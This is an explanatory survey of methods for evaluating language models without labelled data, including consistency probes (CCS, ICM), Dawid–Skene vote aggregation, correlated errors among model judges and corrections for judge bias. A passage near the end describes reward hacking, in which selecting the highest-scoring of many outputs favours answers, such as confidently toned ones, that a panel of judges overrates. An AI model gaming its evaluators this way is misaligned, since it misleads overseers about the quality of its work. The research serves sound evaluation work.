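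Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They could calculate the floor on four: Geometry of Truth (simple factual statements), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), RTE (whether one text implies another) and IMDB (whether a film review is positive). They could not calculate it on the fifth, TruthfulQA, because its right and wrong answers are not negations of each other.

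They measured each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. One was the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true. The other was the prediction of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

Many of the models answered yes too readily, which made contradictions common. At first, the floor accounted for 71–98% of the false agreement between outputs. Gorbett and colleagues then raised the threshold for a "yes" so that each model accepted only as many claims as its probe did, which reduced the floor's share to 30–78%.

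With the bias removed, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted on BoolQ, RTE and IMDB were false. The provable floor on this share was only 2% to 11%. On Geometry of Truth, less than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false. Every model had to answer immediately, so these error rates may be higher than those of models that reason before answering.

Using probes instead of outputs reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims across all five datasets. The probes made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were at least as correlated as the outputs' mistakes (0.28 compared with 0.25).

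### When the floor is too low or too high

A model trained on both claims and their negations learns to give them opposite answers. If it is still wrong about a fact, it will usually flip the pair, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, instead of accepting both. In the example with 100 pairs, suppose training turns all 6 provable errors into flips. The floor falls from 6% to zero, but the number of errors stays at 10.

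Gorbett and colleagues measured this effect by training logistic-regression probes with and without the negations. The table shows how much of the false agreement the floor could prove:

| Dataset | Probes trained on claims only | Probes trained on claims and negations |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth | 98% | 48% |
| BoolQ | 62% | 37% |
| RTE | 60% | 39% |
| IMDB | 59% | 37% |

The Geometry of Truth figures are based on very few errors. For a second kind of probe, the floor's share also fell sharply on BoolQ and RTE, but it changed little on the other two datasets. A floor near zero can therefore mean either that two models share few errors or that their shared errors are consistent.

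The floor can also be too high, because the proof requires every pair to contain exactly one true claim. Suppose a program tries to negate "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and produces "Seventy-two is larger than sixty-one". Both claims are true, and two accurate models will accept both. If this happens in 5 of the 90 pairs without a shared error, the evaluator will count 11 provable errors, although only 10 shared errors exist.

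Gorbett and colleagues avoided most of this risk by building the pairs from the structure of each dataset, but only the Geometry of Truth pairs are strict negations. In each IMDB pair, for instance, one claim is that a review is positive and the other is that it is negative, and a mixed review might be neither. Evaluators who generate their own negations should check a sample by hand.

The floor doesn't show which of the other jointly accepted claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find them from both models' activations. With one kind of probe, its AUROC was 0.82 on the type of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 on other datasets. One model's activations worked as well as both models' together, and probes trained to recognise true claims did better, at 0.90. A more accurate classifier was therefore more useful than a special detector for shared errors, but training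 such a classifier well requires labels.

Evaluators who already have probes can also rank the accepted claims by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting them. This ranking requires no further labels and had an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the kind of probe. Of the tenth of claims ranked most doubtful, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random sample.

### Searching for truth inside a model

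In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used negation more ambitiously, to try to extract information from a language model's activations without labels. A model may output a common misconception because it learned to imitate people, even if its activations contain the information needed to answer correctly.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove its effect on the activations, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

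CCS then trains a linear probe that turns the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05. A probe that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of 0.

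A probe that gives a claim 0 and its negation 1 also has zero loss, so the loss is the same for a probe that is always right and one that is always wrong. Burns and colleagues used each test set's labels to choose whichever way of reading the probe's output was more accurate. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined with "and".

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much more information than CCS found.

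The most promising result came from a test with misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompts did not mislead most of the other models, so this evidence comes from one model.

CCS assumes that few features of a language model other than truth are consistent under negation, and that training will find truth rather than another consistent feature.

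### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no property of a question can achieve the lowest possible loss. Let h be 1 if a question has more than ten words and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h:

loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

The first bracket is h − h, which is zero, and the smaller of h and 1 − h is also always zero. This probe detects long questions and carries no information about cats, but its loss is as low as a perfect truth detector's. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the formula, shows that any CCS probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same loss.

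The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. In one experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of its probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

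Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and have a high loss. To learn this distraction, the CCS probe must respond to a combination of the added word and the label, for example by giving a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". An online discussion, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, points out that truth is also a combination in these pairs, because whether "Yes" is true depends on the question. It is therefore hard to remove distracting combinations from the activations without also removing truth.

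Unlike randomly inserted words such as "banana", opinions do appear in real datasets. When Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They acknowledge that the probe may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

A subtler experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the text in question. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic. She did so correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts, though the probes were still fairly accurate on other topics. Two simpler methods that don't use negation were less affected.

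Harmless changes to the prompt also affected accuracy. On TruthfulQA, CCS was more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally. Without labels, an evaluator would have no principled way to choose between the prompts.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods gave similar answers. This suggests that the negation rule contributes little and that both methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which is sometimes truth.

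Low loss can even be a bad sign. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, some CCS probes had learned only to tell "Yes" from "No", so they gave the same answer to every question. Their loss was about 0.0001, while probes that tracked truth had a loss of about 0.01. Burns and colleagues had trained each probe ten times and kept the version with the lowest loss. Gorbett and colleagues first discarded any probe whose answers hardly varied, because without this step the AUROC in one case ranged from 0.43 to 0.98.

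Researchers could check every feature that satisfies the consistency rule if there were only a few. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people and groups believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. They therefore expect stricter consistency rules to have the same problem. This is plausible, but their experiments tested only the methods available in 2023. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a partial fix, which groups similar activations and normalises each group separately to remove distracting features.

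### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept that many features are consistent under negation, and add a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true/false labels that the model can predict from one another:

score = α × Σ log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

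α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls. Developers can then train the model on the finished labels.

Suppose the claims are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. Labeling the first two true and their reverses false is consistent, but so is the opposite labeling. CCS can't distinguish between the two labelings. ICM can, because a model trained on a lot of text assigns a higher probability to the first.

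Wen and colleagues tested ICM on checking mathematical solutions, spotting common misconceptions and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Helpful and harmless responses (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

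The gap between CCS and ICM comes partly from better labels and partly from a difference in training, since CCS trains a small probe while ICM's labels were used to fine-tune the whole model. But ICM nearly matched reference labels on the first two tasks and beat labels from ordinary annotators on the third.

The consistency rule played a secondary role. Removing it made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca the rule was essential, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label. The rule excluded that useless solution, and the model's existing knowledge determined which of the remaining solutions the search chose.

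ICM therefore assumes that the concept the evaluator wants is the one most natural to the model. Wen and colleagues tested a case where it isn't by inventing a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Labels based on this preference would be perfectly consistent, but ICM had no information about it and did no better than guessing. They say that people still need to check whether a model has interpreted an instruction as intended.

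Human labels also worked better for some harder tasks. Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a reward model, which scores responses during training, for a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it did worse on mathematics and code. With 5,000 training examples each, the reward model based on human labels was more accurate overall than the one based on ICM.

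Some of ICM's success may come from simply showing the model what the task looks like. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* found that prompts with randomly labelled examples closed 53–93% of the accuracy gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Bootstrapping, which puts the model's own predictions into the next round of prompts, was among the most useful parts of ICM and takes less compute than the full method.

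*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods work if the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that generated the data. Coherent labels alone can't establish that the model meets this condition.

### Tests with more realistic data

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, bootstrapping and several related methods on data designed to be less convenient. It didn't test ICM, but bootstrapping often produces labels about as accurate as ICM's.

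They first added distractions to the mathematics problems. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' view that the damage depends on how prominent the distraction is.

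Political leaning was a stronger distraction. Canavan and colleagues asked for the factual accuracy of statements from a fact-checking website, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only methods that combined many principal components avoided this.

The methods also performed poorly when one kind of example was rare or absent. In a test of detecting malicious computer commands, where 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether fifty-one is larger than fifty-two, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with a smaller one. A few labels from an easy, unrelated task can therefore be more useful than a large unlabelled dataset, at least for some models.

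Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. The methods should have assigned high confidence only to answers about mathematics, but they often assigned just as much to the opinions. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same study, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

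Combining CCS with labels from an easier task, or combining many probes, helped only some of the time. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing unsupervised methods on labelled datasets that contain the difficulties expected in practice, because a failure on unlabelled data may go unnoticed.

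## Inferring accuracy from the votes of several models

Without an answer key, an evaluator can infer two models' accuracy from how often they agree on the same yes/no questions only if the models are equally accurate and make independent errors. With a third model, the evaluator can estimate each model's accuracy separately and no longer has to assume they are equally accurate, but the assumption of independent errors is much harder to drop.

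### The Dawid–Skene model

Most methods of this kind build on a model that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each item has a true label, which nobody observes, and that each grader has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. For yes/no labels, the table amounts to the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The model also assumes conditional independence, so the probability of a set of votes is a product:

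P(all votes | true label) = P(vote 1 | true label) × P(vote 2 | true label) × …

Statisticians call this a latent-class model, because the true classes are latent, or hidden.

Dawid and Skene estimated the error tables with expectation-maximisation. The algorithm can start from the majority vote on each item and count how often each grader departs from it. It then uses those error rates to revise the probability of each label, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) point out in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* that the quality of the result depends heavily on the starting point.

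The fitted model gives more weight to graders with higher estimated accuracy. Suppose the estimates for three graders are 90%, 80% and 70%, and yes and no are equally common. If the first grader says yes and the other two say no, the odds of yes are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.96 to 1. A majority vote would return no, but the model gives yes a probability of about 49%.

### How three graders' agreement gives their accuracy

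Take a set of items with equal numbers of yes and no labels, and graders who are equally accurate on both. Two graders with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Now let c = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a grader who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The equation becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = c₁c₂

Three graders form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve grader 1 and dividing by the third leaves only c₁:

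c₁² = (c₁c₂)(c₁c₃) / (c₂c₃)

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c₁² is 0.64 and c₁ is 0.8, which means grader 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for grader 2 and 70% for grader 3. The negative square roots would give accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which the better-than-chance assumption rules out.

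If only two of the three graders share errors, the formula overestimates their accuracy and underestimates the third's. Suppose all three are 80% accurate, but the errors of graders 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5, while grader 3's errors are independent. Graders 1 and 2 then agree on 84% of items, and each agrees with grader 3 on 68%. From these agreement rates, the formula estimates an accuracy of 91% for graders 1 and 2 and 72% for grader 3.

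### Three graders who agree on 68% of items

If all three graders share errors to the same degree, the estimates look normal. Suppose every pair agrees on 68% of items. Each product is then 0.36, each c is 0.6, and the formula gives each grader an estimated accuracy of 80%.

Less accurate graders with correlated errors could produce the same agreement. If p is each grader's error rate and r is the error correlation, two graders are both wrong with probability p² + rp(1 − p). Exactly one is wrong, so they disagree, with probability 2[p − p² − rp(1 − p)], or

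disagreement = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

Two graders who make independent errors on 20% of items disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of items. If each grader's error rate is 30% and their errors have correlation r, they disagree on a fraction 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 − r) of items, which is also 32% when r is about 0.24. Two graders who are 70% accurate and have correlated errors can therefore agree as often as two independent graders who are 80% accurate.

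Looking at all three votes together doesn't distinguish the two cases. In both, the models all vote yes on 26% of items and all vote no on another 26%, and each of the six possible splits occurs on 8%.

Graders that misread the same items can produce this pattern. Suppose the graders all learned the same interpretation of each item from similar training data, and this interpretation is right on five items out of six. Each grader votes for it 80% of the time, and their departures from it are independent. Each grader's accuracy is then 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2, or 70%. Because the votes are independent given the shared interpretation, the Dawid–Skene model fits them perfectly by treating that interpretation as the truth. It therefore estimates each grader's accuracy at 80%, which is the rate at which the graders match the shared interpretation.

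| | Independent graders, 80% accurate | Shared interpretation, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between each pair | 68% | 68% |
| Items with a unanimous verdict | 52% | 52% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 98% | 82% |
| Majority verdicts that are right | 90% | 76% |

More graders of the same kind would make the estimate look better without correcting it. With a hundred graders, the model would recover their shared interpretation almost perfectly and assign nearly 100% probability to its labels, even though one in six would be wrong.

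### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because many conditions have no gold standard, meaning a test that is always right. In *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) considered two imperfect tests given to two populations with different rates of the disease. If the tests err independently given the patient's true condition, the results are enough to estimate both tests' error rates and the disease's prevalence in each population.

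The second population is necessary because two tests on one population give fewer free numbers than unknowns. The tests produce four combinations of results, whose shares must add up to 100%, so only three are free. There are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. The second population adds three free numbers but only one unknown, its own prevalence, for a total of six free numbers and six unknowns. Three tests on one population also balance, with seven free numbers and seven unknowns. In both designs, estimating the unknowns uses every free number, so none remain to test whether the errors are independent.

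Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, applied the approach to machine-learning classifiers and advised that the two classifiers should not make errors for the same reasons. This is hard to arrange. In Evans's example, both classifiers were trained on the same data. They agreed on 140 of 150 items, and the method estimated the first one's accuracy at 94%, but some of that agreement could easily come from shared errors.

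*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes two ways medical tests can share errors. They may measure the same thing, or they may all be more likely to miss a mild case. Model judges can share errors for similar reasons, since they may have learned from the same text and struggle with the same difficult items. Jaffe and colleagues note that the Dawid–Skene model does not account for difficulty, because it gives a grader the same chance of error on every item with a given label.

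Independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared several ways of identifying a gene variant and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* showed in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but that treating one imperfect test as the gold standard is much worse.

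Including the dependence in the model is an obvious improvement, but there are many ways to do so. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) found that the estimated error rates are sensitive to the assumed form of dependence, yet it is nearly impossible to tell from the data which form is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, adds that identifying the right form is typically very difficult even with ten tests.

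In a follow-up study, Albert and Dodd found that the estimates hardly varied with the assumed form of dependence if researchers knew the true condition of even a small percentage of patients.

### Nine judges and 2.18 votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured the dependence among model judges. Nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 human annotators.

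Kohli converts the average correlation r between two judges' errors into a number of effective votes, using a formula from survey sampling. For k judges:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The effective number of independent votes from k judges with average correlation r is k / (1 + (k − 1) × r). With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

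This number describes how much the judges' average error varies, but it does not determine how often a majority vote is right. In the 68% example, with the same correlation of 0.24, the majority vote could be right 58% of the time if the graders often err in pairs, or 86% of the time if they err either alone or all together. Kohli therefore measured the panel's accuracy directly and compared it with a simulation in which judges with the same error tables voted independently. The simulation accounted for differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed.

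| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Predicted accuracy if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

A panel may still be worthwhile because an evaluator without labels can't tell which judge is best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so the panel was better than a judge picked at random.

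Unanimous verdicts were also less accurate than independence would predict. The judges all agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with about 99.98% if their errors had been independent. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right on 63.1% of items.

Some of these shared errors may be faults in the reference. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. If 55 annotators chose one answer and 45 another, judges who side with the 45 all count as wrong, which raises the measured correlation. But this probably isn't the main cause. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and the number was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

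Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason in writing first reduced it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the full panel raised its accuracy by 1.3 points.

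The Dawid–Skene model recovered little of the lost accuracy. On MNLI it scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority vote, perhaps because it gave extra weight to judges that shared errors. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

### Modelling the dependence

Jaffe and colleagues assume that graders fall into groups. Each group has its own hidden source of information, like the shared interpretation in the 68% example, and the sources err independently of one another. For four graders from different groups, the products in the agreement formula must satisfy

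(c₁c₂)(c₃c₄) = (c₁c₄)(c₂c₃)

If graders 1 and 2 belong to the same group, they agree more than their accuracies would explain, and the two sides differ. An evaluator can therefore find the groups without labels.

They tested this on programs for detecting cancer mutations in DNA that laboratories had submitted to a public competition. On three datasets, the average of the rates of missed mutations and false alarms was 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% when the method assumed independence, and 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8% when it allowed for groups. Giving the independence-based method every program's true accuracy did not improve its results, so its weakness was that it counted shared errors as separate evidence.

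Finding the groups requires some graders to be less dependent than others. If all of them draw on one source, the equation holds for every set of four, and the graders look independent.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a more flexible approach, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each judge has a tendency to vote yes, and each pair of judges has a coupling, a number that makes it more or less likely that both vote yes. The couplings may be the same for both true labels or differ between them. The researchers fitted the model to the unlabelled votes of ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and used labels only to measure accuracy:

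| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same couplings | Ising model, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Is the summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These gains are much larger than any Kohli found, but some of them may not come from modelling dependence. About half the summaries were accurate and a simple majority was right only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that most judges leaned strongly towards the same answer. An Ising model can correct for this by requiring more votes for that answer. When the couplings are the same for both labels, the model's best rule is just a weighted vote with a suitable cutoff. Running the Ising model on Kohli's two-answer tasks would show whether the gains carry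 over.

The judges' votes on the summaries were strongly coupled when the summary was accurate and nearly independent when it wasn't. When coupling depends on the label in this way, the amount of agreement is evidence about the label, beyond what the individual votes provide.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also give an example of how badly the independence assumption can fail. Three judges vote no, yes and yes. The probability that the true label is yes is 3.8% when the dependence between the judges is taken into account, but a method that knows each judge's exact error rates and assumes independence gives 96.8%. The example is extreme because two of the three judges are usually wrong, and this combination of votes occurs on only about one item in 400.

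The difficulty that Albert and Dodd identified applies here too. With three judges, even the simpler Ising model has ten unknowns, but the votes provide only seven free numbers. With ten judges, the votes provide far more free numbers than there are unknowns, but the model still has to assume that the couplings between pairs capture all the dependence. Good accuracy on three labelled datasets suggests that this assumption works for those tasks, but it may not work for a new one.

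### Errors that all the judges share

No model of dependence can detect an error that affects every judge equally. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for numerical scores in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Apart from fixed differences between judges, they split each score into the same parts as Gun did for the annual reports: the true quality, a common error and an error specific to the judge. Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from the common error leaves every score unchanged. If nine judges all give an answer about 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and have a confident tone that adds two points to every judge's score. The scores and the disagreement between judges are the same in both cases.

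Averaging the scores doesn't remove the common error either. With nine judges, it divides the variance of the specific errors by nine but leaves that of the common error unchanged.

The problem grows when a developer generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, because this favours answers that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overrating of the chosen answer is at most √(2v log K), plus any constant bias, where K is the number of answers and v is the variance of the panel's average error. If v is 1, the limit is 2.4 points for the best of 16 answers and 3.3 for the best of 256.

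Measuring the common error requires an anchor, an outside measure of quality such as human ratings. But errors in the anchor are easily mistaken for errors in the judges. If the anchor underrates an answer by one point, every judge appears to overrate it by one point. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two anchors with independent errors, such as a program that checks answers and a model that is not on the panel. Comparing the judges' apparent errors against each anchor separates the judges' common error from the anchors' noise.

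The anchors may also share the judges' errors, for instance if human raters and model judges both prefer long answers. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, simulated two anchors, and the evaluator trusts the first completely. The second anchor's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the judges' common error. The estimate of this correlation was accurate when the trusted anchor was sound, but fell to zero when the trusted anchor's errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the common error, so the second anchor wrongly appeared not to share the judges' errors.

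Sunkavalli offers a formula that does not require either anchor to be clean, but it assumes that a single common error affects all the judges equally. The formula has yet to be tried on a real panel that meets its assumptions. Two real panels, one of three people rating stories and one of six language models from different providers, failed a preliminary test of them. For the language models, Sunkavalli built anchors with known correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 and applied the formula anyway. It gave 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

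### Reporting a range

An evaluator can report every value that fits the votes and whatever else is known, instead of choosing a model of dependence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) does this for the share of items whose true label is yes. If the items are a system's outputs and yes means correct, this share is the system's accuracy.

Without outside information, the range is 0% to 100%, however many models vote and however often they repeat their answers, because the models might vote the same way whether the true label is yes or no. Their votes would then carry no information about the label. Assuming that true items receive at least as many yes votes as false ones doesn't narrow the range, because this still allows both to receive the same number.

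The range becomes useful once the evaluator knows a minimum for a model's sensitivity and specificity. Let w be the share of items that the model marks yes, a its minimum sensitivity and b its minimum specificity. The model marks at least a of the true items yes, so the true share can't be more than w/a. It marks at most 1 − b of the false items yes, which gives a lower limit:

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ true share ≤ w/a

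Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 responses that experts had labelled as toxic or not. GPT-4 marked 56.2% of them as toxic, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871. The formula gives a range of 49.7% to 70.7%, and the true share was 65.0%. Allowing for sampling error in GPT-4's measured sensitivity and specificity widens the range to 46.8% to 74.4%.

Adding two more models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, did not narrow the range. Both were less accurate than GPT-4, and without an assumption about dependence, their votes added no information to GPT-4's. All three models missed 14.2% of the toxic responses.

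The range also depends on which data the evaluator keeps. If the evaluator stores only how many models marked each response as toxic, not which ones, the range widens from 49.7–70.7% to 34.8–73.1%, because GPT-4's votes are mixed with those of much weaker models. For another 28,194 responses, only these counts were available, and the range was 55.4% to 100%.

An evaluator can also report a range for the three graders who agree on 68% of items. If the correlation between their errors is between 0 and 0.3, their accuracy is between 65% and 80%. At a correlation of 0.36, it would be 50%. Contradictory answers can show that some errors are shared, but not how high the correlation could be. To set that upper limit, the evaluator needs labelled items from a similar task. In Kohli's data, about 200 were enough for a stable estimate of the number of effective votes.

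## Model judges whose error rates depend on the system they grade

Evaluators can also use labelled answers to correct a single judge's score. The usual correction comes from medical testing and assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on every system it grades. If the judge approves a larger share of one system's wrong answers than of another's, the correction can make the comparison between them less accurate.

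### From pass rate to accuracy

A judge's pass rate depends on its own error rates as well as on the system's accuracy. If θ is the accuracy,

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, gives a system that is 50% accurate a pass rate of 60%. But it underrates very good systems, since a perfect one would score 90%. The pass rate equals the accuracy only for a system that is 75% accurate.

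Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), which returns the true 50%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2026) apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to model judges. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a small sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked. Their confidence interval accounts for the limited size of both the calibration set and the test. In the example, their formula gives a 95% interval of about ±9 points with 200 human labels split evenly between right and wrong answers, however many other answers the judge marks.

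One test of the method used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration, the correction removed most of the bias in the estimated win rates of six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But each model's calibration set apparently came from its own comparisons, so this experiment didn't test whether error rates measured on one model apply to another.

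### When one system's errors are more persuasive

Suppose a second system is also 50% accurate, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity on them is only 0.5. An evaluator who measured the judge's error rates on the first system and used them for both would get:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Pass rate | 60% | 70% |
| Corrected with the first system's error rates | 50% | 67% |
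| Corrected with its own error rates | 50% | 50% |

The shared correction increases a false gap of 10 points to 17. When two systems share the same error rates, the correction reduces to

corrected gap = gap in pass rates / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For any imperfect judge that does better than chance, the denominator is between 0 and 1, so the shared correction enlarges the gap in pass rates without reversing it. If the judge ranks two systems in the wrong order, the corrected pass rates keep that order and put the systems further apart.

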